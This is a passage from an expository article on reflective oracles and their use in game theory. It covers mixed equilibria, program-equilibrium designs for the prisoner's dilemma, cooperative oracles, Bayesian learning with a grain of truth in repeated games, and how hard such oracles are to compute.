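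If Holmes goes to Dover, going there too is worth 1 to Moriarty and stopping at Canterbury is worth 0, so Moriarty's machine always outputs 1. If Holmes stops at Canterbury, Dover is worth 1/3 to Moriarty and Canterbury is worth 1, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1/6. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability h, the machine therefore outputs 1 with probability (1 + 5h)/6. By the same calculation, Holmes's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − 5m/6, where m is the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover.

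If m were above 3/5, Holmes would have to stop at Canterbury, and Moriarty would have to follow him there, making m zero. If m were below 3/5, Holmes would have to go to Dover, and Moriarty would too, making m 1. So m is 3/5. Since Moriarty is therefore randomizing, (1 + 5h)/6 must equal 1/2, which gives h = 2/5. Von Neumann and Morgenstern found the same probabilities in 1944.

Unlike a one-sample program, Moriarty's machine uses how much better one station is than the other to set the probability in its second step. Nobody has to solve the game in advance.

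### A meeting with three equilibria

Two friends have agreed to meet but forgot to say where. Each gets 2 if both go to the café, 1 if both go to the station, and 0 if they miss each other. Action 1 is going to the café, and we divide the payoffs by 2. If one friend goes to the café with probability h, the other's machine outputs 1 with probability (1 + 3h)/4.

This is above 1/2 when h is above 1/3 and below 1/2 when h is below 1/3. So there are three possibilities:

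| Each friend goes to the café | Probability that the machine outputs 1 | They meet | Each friend expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | Always | 2 |
| Never | 1/4 | Always | 1 |
| 1/3 of the time | 1/2 | 5/9 of the time | 2/3 |

A reflective oracle can produce any of them. The definition doesn't favour the café, even though both friends would prefer it. The machine Echo, which queries the oracle about itself and returns the answer, had three consistent values for the same reason.

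### Who picks the equilibrium

Suppose the friends consult different oracles. One oracle sends everyone in this game to the café, and the other sends everyone to the station. Each is reflective, because it answers correctly about players that use it. But the friends go to different places and get nothing. The theorem guarantees equilibrium only if all the players share one oracle, and that oracle already determines where they will meet.

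The main objection to treating reflective oracles as an explanation of equilibrium is that the shared oracle gives each friend the right expectation about the other, and forming that expectation is the hard part of the meeting problem.

*Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) described an earlier version of the model. In the discussion below the post, Fallenstein agreed that the oracle determines which equilibrium the players reach, but hesitated to call each oracle a method for selecting equilibria, because many oracles give the same equilibrium in a given game and differ only in their answers about other things.

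Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know, and they find it hard to justify assuming that they all have the same oracle. They suggest the assumption is more natural when a player is predicting its own later behaviour, when the players share a culture, or when they are parts of one larger agent. If a single agent does all the predicting, there would naturally be only one oracle. A common culture could explain why both friends expect the café, but then the culture solves the coordination problem and the oracle only represents the result.

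Classical game theory also assumes, without explaining how, that players arrive at the same equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues set out to remove a different assumption, that players are special objects outside the ordinary workings of the world, and they succeed if we allow the shared oracle.

The assumption also matters less in some games. If a game has only one equilibrium, as matching pennies does, every reflective oracle gives the same equilibrium. In a two-person zero-sum game with several equilibria, any equilibrium strategy for one player is a best response to any equilibrium strategy for the other, so their strategies still form an equilibrium even when the players consult different oracles.

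If the players submit programs, one of them can sometimes escape a bad equilibrium. If the oracle would send both friends to the station, one friend could instead submit a program that always goes to the café. The other friend's world model contains this program, so the oracle reports that the café is better, and both get 2. Two players who use the oracle are therefore in equilibrium in the original game, but their programs are not always an equilibrium of the program game. Where the players' interests conflict, the same move benefits the player whose program responds less to the other's.

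### Noise and shared answers

The *MIRIx Stanford report* (2015) looks for versions of the oracle that match other kinds of equilibrium. One idea is to add a little noise to the oracle's answers and see which equilibria remain as the noise shrinks to zero.

This noise removes some bad equilibria. Without it, both friends could go to the station in equilibrium even if meeting there were worth nothing, because neither would gain by going to the café alone. With noise, the other friend occasionally goes to the café, so going there is strictly better. But when meeting at the station is worth 1, all three equilibria survive.

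The workshop also considered an oracle whose random answers to different players can be correlated, which could help the friends. If they go to the café together a third of the time and to the station together otherwise, each has an expected payoff of 4/3, twice as much as when they randomize independently.

But these players ignore any connection between their own action and the other player's. If correlated answers from the oracle let the second player win matching pennies every time, the first player would see only that the second shows heads half the time, so it would expect no gain from changing its strategy.

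### Why these players defect

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose action 1 is cooperation and the payoffs are divided by 5. If the opponent cooperates with probability c, the player's machine outputs 1 with probability (4 − c)/10. That probability is between 0.3 and 0.4 whatever the opponent does, so the oracle must answer 0. Two such players always defect and each get a payoff of 1 before the division.

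In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, players that consult a reflective oracle defect even if they have identical code and ask the oracle the same question. When a player considers cooperating, it changes its own action but holds its copy's action fixed. Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should cooperate because they will make the same choice, a view he called superrationality. Causal decision theory, which these players follow, ignores this connection because one player's action doesn't cause the other's. Fallenstein accepted that the players defect, but did not recommend it.

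The *MIRIx Stanford report* tries replacing causal with evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what taking it would indicate. Suppose there is a 99% chance that both players cooperate and a 1% chance that both defect. A player who cooperates can then expect the other to have cooperated too, for a payoff of 3, while a player who defects can expect mutual defection and a payoff of 1. Cooperation is therefore better, even as the chance of defection shrinks to zero.

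This definition allows too many outcomes. A commenter on the report showed that an outcome qualifies if, for each alternative action a player could take, some choice by the other player would make the result no better. So the friends can be in equilibrium when one always goes to the café and the other to the station. The author agreed that the definition was probably wrong and proposed another, then decided that the new one seemed wrong too. Later constructions use oracles that answer questions about conditional probabilities. They allow mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but also mutual defection.

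### Copying the opponent's probability

A simpler way to get cooperation is to keep the reflective oracle and change the program that consults it. The program cooperates outright with probability ε. Otherwise it cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. To do this, it picks a random number r between 0 and 1, asks the oracle whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is above r, and cooperates if it is. It needs only enough digits of r to tell r apart from that probability.

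This is ε-grounded FairBot with a question in place of a simulation. If two copies each cooperate with probability x, then

x = ε + (1 − ε)x,

so εx = ε and x = 1. They can't have different probabilities, because each program falls short of full cooperation by only 1 − ε times the other's shortfall. Both shortfalls must therefore be zero.

If ε is zero, the equation becomes x = x, and a reflective oracle could return any probability of cooperation from 0 to 1. For any positive ε, full cooperation is the only solution. With the oracle there is no chain of calls, so a small ε doesn't make the program slower.

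The program has the same payoffs against other programs, and the same limit of 1/3 on ε, as ε-grounded FairBot. A player that uses the oracle to make a best response defects against it and gets only 1.2 when ε is 0.05, although the player's owner could have got 3 by submitting a program that always cooperates.

A very small ε makes cooperation fragile. Suppose the opponent tries to cooperate slightly less often than the copying program does, by a fixed amount d. If d is smaller than ε, the only consistent answer is that the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − d/ε:

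| ε | d | Copying program cooperates | Opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 98% | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 81% | 80% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | Never |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1% | Never |

In the second row, the opponent gets about 2.79 instead of 3, so it doesn't profit. But a program could also fall short by accident, for example by underestimating the other's probability by 1%, and the effect on cooperation would be the same.

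### Rejecting forecasts that both players could improve on

Another design aims for superrational outcomes by making inefficient forecasts impossible. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no player could do better without another doing worse. The program LP, short for "locally Pareto", works as follows in the prisoner's dilemma:

1. Ask the oracle for LP's own probability of cooperating, x, and the opponent's, y, to within a small error.
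2. Check whether both players would gain if both cooperated slightly more often.
3. If so, cooperate with probability ε and otherwise act according to x. If not, just act according to x.

With the payoffs used here, a small equal increase in x and y raises both players' payoffs by 3 − x − y times the increase, so both gain whenever both probabilities can rise. Suppose the oracle forecasts that x is 0.5 and y is 0.2. With ε = 0.05, LP would then cooperate with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, so the forecast would be false and a reflective oracle can't give it. In the only forecasts left, at least one player almost always cooperates, and all of these are close to Pareto optimal. ε must be much larger than the error in the first step, or a false forecast could still count as accurate.

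LP reaches a Pareto optimal outcome against any opponent, but that outcome isn't always good for LP's owner. Against an unconditional defector, LP must cooperate and get 0, because the defector's payoff of 5 makes the outcome Pareto optimal. Two copies of LP may also reach an outcome in which one exploits the other.

A modified version defects if its forecast payoff is clearly below 1, the minimax payoff, so it almost always defects against a defector. Two copies reach a nearly Pareto-optimal outcome that gives each about 1 or more, but this still allows a wide range of outcomes. At one extreme, one player always cooperates and gets 1, while the other cooperates a third of the time and gets about 4.33.

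Requiring a higher payoff can make mutual defection a consistent forecast again. If each program defects whenever its forecast payoff is below 2, a forecast of mutual defection gives each a payoff of 1, so both defect. If both require more than 3, no outcome meets both requirements, and they end up defecting. A less risky rule bases the requirement on the opponent's gain. For example, a program could defect only if it gains less than half as much over mutual defection as its opponent does. When both would gain nothing, neither meets this condition for defecting, so the search for joint improvements continues.

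LP checks only small changes, so it can miss a better outcome that requires a large one. If the oracle sends both friends to the station, each going to the café slightly more often would mainly make them miss each other. A small joint increase would benefit both only if their probabilities of choosing the café already added up to more than 2/3, so LP accepts the station. A program could be written to make the large switch to the café, but it would risk going there alone if its opponent didn't switch too.

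### Choosing a better oracle

*Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) starts from the fact that many different oracles are reflective. For example, if two players each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other cooperates, any shared probability is consistent. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle that makes both players cooperate with certainty in this case, even without ε. In the meeting game, both friends go to the café with this oracle.

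If Pareto optimality were defined over all possible players, every oracle would be Pareto optimal, because for every program with a payoff function there is another with the opposite one. For example, moving two prisoners from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be worse for a jailer who wants them to serve long sentences.

Garrabrant's solution considers which programs depend on which others. One program depends on another if it queries the oracle about it, directly or through a chain of other programs. The prisoners depend on each other but not on the jailer, so the jailer's preferences don't count in their game. A later version of the definition also requires that an improvement in one game leave unrelated games unchanged. Otherwise, an oracle could help players in one game while harming players in an unrelated one.

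If players form an infinite chain in which each depends on the next, there may be no oracle that is optimal for all of them, and the definition then accepts limits of optimal oracles. For games with finitely many players who depend only on each other, the later work claims that a cooperative oracle exists that is optimal for all of them.

A cooperative oracle can choose only among forecasts that the programs would make true. Two players that make best responses in the prisoner's dilemma still defect, because their code never produces any other move. The oracle also can't secure cooperation between two programs that each cooperate exactly as often as the other if one is changed to cooperate slightly less often, because mutual defection becomes the only consistent forecast.

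Requiring Pareto optimality can also leave several possible outcomes. One friend may prefer the café and the other the station, while both would rather meet than not. Meeting at either place is then Pareto optimal, and the oracle still has to select one.

Garrabrant hopes to make the division of gains an individual decision, in which each player's program states what it considers fair. Suppose one player proposes how to split $100, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The responder thinks an equal split is fair and rejects an offer of $40 with probability 1/6. A proposer who tries to keep $60 then expects $50, the same as from offering half, and the responder expects about $33. Proposers therefore gain nothing by asking for more than half, and players with somewhat different ideas of fairness still usually reach a deal. Garrabrant calls the question of what a player should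 consider fair "still wide open".

The work has remained informal. Garrabrant stopped writing the planned series of posts because a coauthor was preparing a paper, and when a reader later asked about it, Garrabrant could point only to another forum post, which states the main theorems but omits the full proofs. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding a Pareto-optimal equilibrium in a game with finitely many players and moves. *strategy nonconvexity induced by a choice of potential oracles* notes that the cooperative results use a different setting from the usual reflective oracle results, which concern fixed points among the oracle's complete tables of answers. Its author extended the existence proof to those tables, but a technical gap between the two settings remained.

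## Players that learn about each other over time

In earlier sections, each player knew its opponent's program or had a model of the world that contained it. Often, though, a player sees only its opponent's actions. Players who meet many times can learn from each other's past actions, but the circularity remains, because each tries to predict a player that is learning about it.

### Learning by updating beliefs

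Suppose two players play the same game forever and see every action. A Bayesian player starts with a list of strategies its opponent might be using and a probability for each. After every round, it multiplies each strategy's probability by the chance that the strategy would have produced the opponent's latest action. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

For example, a player might think it equally likely that its opponent always cooperates or flips a fair coin each round to decide whether to cooperate. After five rounds of cooperation, the probability that the opponent always cooperates rises from 50% to about 97%, but a single defection would reduce it to zero.

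The player then chooses the strategy with the highest expected total payoff. Later payoffs count for less, which keeps the totals finite. With a discount factor of 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a payoff of 3 in every round is worth 30 in total.

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies this kind of learning in a repeated game. Each player knows its own payoffs but not the others', and plays a best response to its private beliefs about the others' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer assume that each player's beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they call a grain of truth. They show that the players then eventually predict future play accurately, and that their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

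A player can learn to predict its opponent even if it starts by giving the opponent's actual strategy only a small probability, because too many bad predictions would contradict that probability. Suppose the opponent's strategy is to cooperate in every round, and the player gives this strategy a probability of 1/1,000. The player must then give any run of cooperation from the first round, however long, a probability of at least 1/1,000. If it predicted cooperation with a probability of 90% or less in 66 rounds, it would give the whole run a probability of at most 0.9⁶⁶, which is below 1/1,000. It can therefore make predictions this poor in at most 65 rounds, although those rounds could come at any time.

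Once the predictions are accurate, each player is responding optimally to what the others actually do, so their play looks like an equilibrium of the repeated game. There may be many such equilibria. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players, both permanent cooperation and permanent defection are equilibrium outcomes.

The theorem takes the players' beliefs as given. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that class. A class containing only one equilibrium strategy for each player meets this condition trivially, but then the players have nothing to learn.

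### A small class that works

Wyeth and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example from Kalai and Lehrer's paper. The game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the class consists of grim triggers with a deadline. The strategy G(t) cooperates until somebody defects or round t arrives, and defects from then on. G(∞) has no deadline, so it never defects first.

Suppose a player believes that its opponent is using either G(∞) or G(11), and the discount factor is 0.9. If the opponent is going to defect in round 11, the player does best to defect in round 10, which is worth 5 + 9 = 14 points counted from that round. Cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 30 points against G(∞) and 11.1 against G(11), counted from the same round. So the player should use G(∞) if it thinks G(11) is less than about 85% likely, and otherwise G(10), both of which are in the class.

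The same is true for any other beliefs over the class. After a defection, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should too. Before that, the player only has to decide when to defect first, and every choice corresponds to some G(t). Two such players therefore have a grain of truth about each other. They either cooperate forever or reach a point after which both always defect.

Leike and colleagues point out that the class loses this property if tit for tat is added. Suppose a player has just defected, so its opponent will defect in the next round whether it is playing a grim trigger or tit for tat. After that, a grim trigger would keep defecting forever, while tit for tat would return to cooperation if the player did. The player can find out which strategy it faces by cooperating for two rounds. Compared with defecting forever, this loses 1.9 discounted points against a grim trigger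 and gains 17 against tit for tat, if the player goes on cooperating with it. The test is worthwhile if the chance that the opponent is playing tit for tat is above about 10%. Neither a grim trigger nor tit for tat would run this test, so the best response is outside the enlarged class.

We could add the missing strategy, but then players would have to allow for opponents that use it, and the best response would usually change again. The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) described this cycle when it announced Leike and colleagues' result.

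### Why the computable strategies are not enough

Including every strategy that a computer program can follow also fails to end the cycle, even in matching pennies.

Suppose the second player, who wants the coins to differ, gives positive probability to every computable strategy and plays a best response. If this best response were computable and deterministic, the first player could run the same program and match the second player's coin in every round. The matching strategy would also be computable, so the second player would give it positive probability and eventually learn to predict it. A best response would then show the other side and win the next round, but the program that the first player copies never does. So the best response can't be computable, and the class doesn't contain it.

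Letting the program randomise doesn't solve the problem for the class. The first player can calculate which side the program is more likely to show and choose that side, which wins at least about half the time. The second player would learn to predict these choices as well, and could then win every round.

A player who considers all strategies, computable or not, cannot give each one a positive probability, because there are as many strategies as real numbers.

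### A class that contains its own best responses

In their solution, Leike and colleagues fix one reflective oracle and use the class of all strategies that a program with access to it can follow. This class includes every computable strategy, since a program doesn't have to use the oracle.

The oracle also makes it possible to list the class. Programs that may run forever can leave some probability unassigned, and the oracle assigns it, so every program defines a complete strategy.

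Two steps remain. The first is to show that a player's beliefs are themselves a strategy in the class. These beliefs are a mixture of all the strategies, in which the nth program on the list has a positive weight wₙ. The mixture therefore gives each history at least wₙ times the probability that the nth strategy gives it. If the weights add up to 1, a program with the oracle can estimate the mixture's predictions to any precision. It finds each strategy's probabilities by binary search and stops when the remaining weights are too small to matter.

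Weights based on program length are often harder to handle, because a program may be able to approximate them only from below and their total may be less than 1. The mixture predicts the next action by dividing by the probability of the history so far, so underestimating that probability makes the prediction too high. Wyeth and colleagues therefore write a program that has access to its own code and queries the oracle for the probability it gave to the earlier rounds. The program can then divide by that probability without having to run itself.

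The second step is to show that a best response to the mixture is also in the class. Suppose the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. Payoffs more than 44 rounds ahead then account for less than 1% of the maximum total, so a program can estimate each action's value to any desired precision by looking far enough ahead. To compare the actions, it uses the same kind of oracle query as in a one-shot game, which again allows random choices between equally good actions.

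The best response therefore belongs to the class, and the mixture gives it positive weight. The argument from matching pennies no longer works, because the first player can ask the oracle about the second player's program but can't reproduce the oracle's random answers. Every Bayesian player has a deterministic best response too, but Leike and colleagues note that it is typically outside the class.

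The same method covers players who know each other's strategies. For any computable game, even one that goes on forever, the class contains a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in which every player responds optimally after every possible history, including those that never occur.

### What the first solution left out

In 2016, Leike and colleagues announced their result as a full solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. The proofs for several players are in Leike's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Wyeth and colleagues, including two of the three original authors, later concluded that the paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution.

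The 2016 paper constructed a class of environments, where an environment is everything a player interacts with, including the game and the other players. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem instead needs a class of strategies, with beliefs about each opponent's strategy. The 2016 paper said the theorem applied immediately, but didn't construct this class or prove that the theorem's conditions held. Its main result concerned unknown games, where the players use a different method of learning. It also said that every player must know that the others are Bayesian, but Wyeth and colleagues say this isn't required.

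The later paper constructs the strategies and the mixture explicitly and proves that they meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions.

### Known games: play close to an equilibrium

The first convergence result concerns a repeated game with computable payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees every action, uses the mixture as its belief about each opponent, and plays a best response from the class. For any margin ε above zero, there is then, with probability 1, a time after which the players' behaviour is ε-close to play in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching to another strategy. (Here ε is a margin of error and has nothing to do with random stopping.)

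In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up showing heads about half the time. Wyeth and colleagues find this surprising, since a Bayesian player never has a positive reason to randomise. A player that thinks its opponent favours heads makes a definite choice. But its opponent is learning too, and both players' predictions can be accurate only if they are close to one half.

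The result doesn't show which equilibrium the players will reach, or justify playing an equilibrium strategy from the start. In an example from Wyeth and colleagues, a player who has seen an opponent usually choose rock in similar games of rock-paper-scissors should choose paper.

### Unknown games: why players have to explore

The second result does not assume that players know the game. A player sees only its own actions, observations and payoffs, and at first it may not know that other players exist. Its beliefs cover every environment that a program with the shared oracle can produce. These environments include the real game with the real opponents, so the player's beliefs still contain a grain of truth.

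Bayesian players can still fail to learn. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies who don't know what game they are in. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads. The first player wins when the coins match, so it wins 2/3 of the rounds and the second wins 1/3. Either could win every round by changing its strategy.

But each player's prior gives a high probability to a hell, in which the player gets nothing for the rest of the game if it ever departs from its pattern. A patient second player expects about 1/3 of the maximum payoff if it keeps to its pattern. It won't experiment if it thinks the chance of hell is above 2/3, because its expected payoff would be below 1/3 even if it won every round when there was no hell. A chance above 1/3 is enough to deter the first player. Their experience never corrects these beliefs, because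 the harmless environment and the one with a hell produce exactly the same results as long as nobody deviates.

Known games avoid this trap because the players know what each combination of actions pays. In unknown games, Leike and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which works as follows:

1. Pick one environment at random, using the player's current probabilities.
2. Follow a best strategy for that environment for a set number of rounds.
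3. Update the probabilities and start again.

The rounds in the second step must cover nearly all of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 29 rounds cover 95% of it. The share left out must shrink towards zero over time, so the periods get longer.

If a player thinks there is a 10% chance that departing from its pattern is harmless and profitable, it acts on that possibility in about 10% of periods, so it soon finds out whether departing is harmful. Over time, the expected gap between its payoff and the best payoff still available shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.

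It follows that if all players use Thompson sampling, the probability that any given player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This is weaker in one way than the result for known games, because players can keep lapsing forever if the lapses become rare enough. The players also learn only about situations they reach, so the equilibrium need not be subgame perfect.

The guarantee is only that the player learns to get the best payoff still available, so it doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes. If hell is real and the player falls into it while exploring, that payoff is zero, and the player counts as optimal from then on.

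Wyeth and colleagues also found that Thompson sampling places stricter conditions on the weights than the mixture does. The weights must add up to 1 and a program must be able to estimate them, because a player has to draw one environment at random.

Neither result specifies how long convergence takes. Suppose a strategy's weight halves with each bit of its program, so that a program of 1,000 bits (125 characters) has weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The earlier bound on mistakes then allows a player facing an unconditional cooperator of that length to give cooperation a probability of 90% or less in as many as 6,578 rounds, and those rounds can come arbitrarily late.

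### Nachbar's conditions

Before the oracle construction, several theorems suggested that no interesting class could work. John Nachbar published two of them, in 1997 and 2005. As Wyeth and colleagues summarise them, they apply to repeated games such as matching pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a player who must choose a definite action first is at a disadvantage. In these games, no class of strategies can have all four of these properties:

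- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping heads and tails, lead to another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** there is some fixed number ε above zero such that, for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic strategy that only ever takes actions the first one takes with probability above ε.
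- **Consistency:** each player always has a strategy in the class that comes within ε of a best response.

The conflict resembles the argument against the class of computable strategies. If a player could replace its random best response with a deterministic one from the class, then by symmetry there would be an opponent that outguesses it every time. The player would learn to predict this opponent, so it would no longer want to play the deterministic strategy.

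The oracle class has the other three properties but lacks purity. The programs that can use the oracle can be numbered, so a strategy D can ask the oracle in round t whether program t is more likely than not to show heads after the history so far. D shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any deterministic strategy in the class is program n for some n, and in round n D certainly shows the opposite side. The deterministic strategy therefore takes an action that D takes with probability zero, which violates purity.

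Requiring pure strategies is more restrictive with the oracle than it usually is. Some strategies randomise because a definite answer from the oracle would be false, and their randomness can't always be removed without leaving the class. In other settings, people can usually replace a coin flip with a definite choice.

### Exact ties and the result of Foster and Young

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) give a different argument, which doesn't depend on the players' initial beliefs or how they learn. In their version of matching pennies, the winner gets a prize such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other values each prize. These values are drawn at random from a continuous range before play begins, and then stay fixed.

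For both players to predict well, at least one must randomise, since no pair of definite moves is stable. But a rational player randomises only if both actions are exactly equally good. Suppose the first player values a match on heads at 1.03, a match on tails at 1 and a mismatch at 0. It is indifferent in the current round only if it predicts heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.03, or about 0.4926. After ten rounds there are about a million possible histories, and each leads to one prediction. If the required probability is drawn from a continuous range, the chance that any of these predictions equals it is zero, and the same is true after any number of rounds.

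So with probability 1, neither player ever randomises, and in every round at least one of them predicts badly. Foster and Young extend the argument to players who also care about future rounds. According to the published abstract of *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, substantial errors then occur in a positive fraction of rounds.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid this conclusion by rejecting the continuous range. Every payoff in their setting must be computable, and there are only countably many computable numbers, so each can have a positive probability. They add that the mixture includes programs that sometimes run forever, and that the oracle can create an exact tie between the values of two actions by dividing up those programs' missing probability.

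This escape is valid but narrow. Foster and Young's theorem covers every way of forming predictions from past play, including those that use an oracle, so players with the oracle would also fail if payoffs could be any real number. Restricting payoffs to computable numbers is reasonable for programs, which have to store them somehow, but convergence then depends on ties that an arbitrarily small change in a payoff could break.

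Counting histories shows how the two results fit together. If players care only about the current round, and the oracle and the prior are fixed before the payoffs are known, then players who need different predictions to be indifferent must have seen different histories. Each round of matching pennies has four possible outcomes, so 26 rounds produce about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ histories. If a player's point of indifference could be any of 10¹⁶ numbers, there are too few histories for each number to have its own prediction. A 27th round produces enough, at least in principle. The number of rounds needed is finite for payoffs with any fixed number of digits, but it grows without limit as more digits are allowed, and no number of rounds is enough for a continuous range.

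Another solution is to give up exact optimisation. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players form hypotheses about each other's strategies, test them against recent actions and adopt new ones when a test fails. Their strategies only have to come within ε of a best response, so they can randomise between actions with nearly equal payoffs without needing an exact tie or an oracle to create one.

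### Agents that predict their own actions

A player may also be uncertain about its own future behaviour. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, called Self-AIXI. It is a variant of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which plans its actions while considering every computable environment. Self-AIXI replaces most of this planning with prediction. It has one mixture of possible environments and another of strategies that it might be following. It chooses the action that would be best if it then behaved as predicted.

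Suppose an agent loses 1 point for starting a course and gains 3 for finishing it. A planner that would choose to finish the course values starting it at 2 points. If a self-predicting agent thinks it has only a 20% chance of finishing, it values starting at −0.4 points and doesn't enrol.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour would approach AIXI's, but they assumed that the agent's own strategy belongs to the class over which it makes predictions, and they didn't construct a class with this property. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle form such a class. The argument still depends on a technical condition on how the agent would behave in situations it doesn't bring about. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this condition holds for any combination of strategies and environments.

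Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend self-prediction to agents with beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and its surroundings. An agent's own action can then be evidence about what other agents will do. Kalai and Lehrer's players can't draw this inference because they treat the strategies of different players as independent.

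Suppose an agent playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma thinks that its opponent will make the same choice it does with probability c, and will otherwise cooperate half the time. The agent then expects 3(1 + c)/2 points from cooperating and 3 − 2c from defecting, so cooperation is better if c is above 3/7, or about 43%. The causal decision theorists of the previous section would defect whatever the value of c.

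Meulemans and colleagues argue that such beliefs follow naturally from a preference for simple explanations. Describing two unrelated agents with programs of 1,000 bits each takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. A prior that halves the weight for each extra bit therefore gives much more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. Meulemans and colleagues build on reflective oracles to ensure that these agents have a grain of truth.

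With a grain of truth, the agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, up to a margin of ε. Each agent's strategy is then a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are connected with the others' actions. Such an equilibrium doesn't have to be a Nash equilibrium, so it can include mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent's beliefs may be wrong about what would happen if it took actions it never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates because it expects others to mirror its choice never finds out what they would do if it defected.

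## How hard a reflective oracle is to compute

The proof that reflective oracles exist doesn't show how to find one, and no ordinary program can be one. But a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to a reflective oracle.

### Four levels of computability

Wyeth and colleagues distinguish four levels of computability. Each level includes everything in the rows above it:

| Level | What a program can produce | Example |
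|---|---|---|
| Computable | The exact answer | Whether a number is prime |
| Computable to any chosen precision | A number within any margin we ask for | 1/√2, the probability that a reflective oracle answers 1 to Checker's query about itself |
| Approximable from below | Numbers that never fall and converge to the answer | The probability that a program with coin flips ever halts |
| Limit-computable | Numbers that converge to the answer but may rise and fall on the way | Whether a program runs forever (1 for yes, 0 for no) |

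To approximate a halting probability from below, we can try every sequence of coin flips for more and more steps and add up the probabilities of the runs that halt. If the total is 0.3 after a million steps, the true probability is at least 0.3, but it could be much higher, because some of the remaining runs may halt later. If we also had upper bounds that converged to the true probability, we could compute it to any precision by waiting until the upper and lower bounds were close enough.

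We can guess whether a program runs forever by starting with 1, meaning yes, and changing to 0 if the program halts. This guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is 1, we can't tell whether it will change. No algorithm can approximate the right answer from below for every program, because a lower bound above 0 would prove that the program runs forever. We could then solve the halting problem by waiting until we found such a bound or the program halted.

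### Why no ordinary program is enough

Suppose a program could compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to any precision. We could then write a machine, Spoiler, that estimates to within 1/3 the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (Spoiler, 1/2). Spoiler outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

If Spoiler outputs 1, a reflective oracle must answer 1 with certainty. The estimate is then at least 2/3, so Spoiler outputs 0, a contradiction. If Spoiler outputs 0, the oracle must answer 0, the estimate is at most 1/3, and Spoiler outputs 1, also a contradiction. Leike and colleagues use a machine like this in one of their proofs.

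Contrarian doesn't cause this problem because it acts on a random answer from the oracle, whereas Spoiler calculates the probability and so always outputs the same thing.

A program that flips coins to produce its answers can't be a reflective oracle either. If it always halted, we could calculate its answer probabilities to any precision by trying all sequences of coin flips, and then build Spoiler from them.

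Approximating the answers from below is also impossible. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to some query, and let N be a machine that makes this query and outputs the opposite of the answer. N outputs 1 with probability 1 − x, so the oracle must answer 0 to (N, r) whenever r is above 1 − x. So if our approximation for (N, r) rises above zero, x is at most 1 − r. Trying every r would give upper bounds that converge to x. Together with the lower bounds, they would give x to any precision, which Spoiler rules out.

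### A search for a reflective oracle

The remaining level is limit-computability, and Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle reaches it. Their method starts with a numbered list of all possible queries. At stage k, the search works with a table of answers to the first k queries:

1. Give each of these queries a probability of answering 1 that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. A probability from the previous stage can change by at most 2⁻ᵏ.
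2. Run the machine in each query for at most k steps, on every sequence of coin flips. When a machine calls the oracle, use the probabilities in the table, but reduce the chance of each answer by 2⁻ᵏ. In the cases this leaves over, stop the run without an output. Also stop it if the machine asks about a query that is not yet in the table.
3. Add up how often each machine output 1 and 0. For a query (M, p), reject the table if M output 1 with probability above p and the table's answer isn't 1, or if M output 0 with probability above 1 − p and the table's answer isn't 0.
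4. If the table passes, go on to stage k + 1. If every possible table at this stage fails, go back a stage and try another one there.

Each test takes a finite time because it involves finitely many machines, steps and coin flips.

Suppose the first query on the list is (Contrarian, 1/2), and Contrarian takes three steps to run. At stages 1 and 2 the test ends before Contrarian outputs anything, so every answer passes. If the search chose 1 at both stages, then at stage 3 it can keep 1 or move to 7/8. With 7/8, Contrarian receives the answer 1 with probability 7/8 − 1/8 = 3/4, so it outputs 0 with probability 3/4. The oracle would then have to answer 0, so 7/8 fails, and 1 fails for the same reason.

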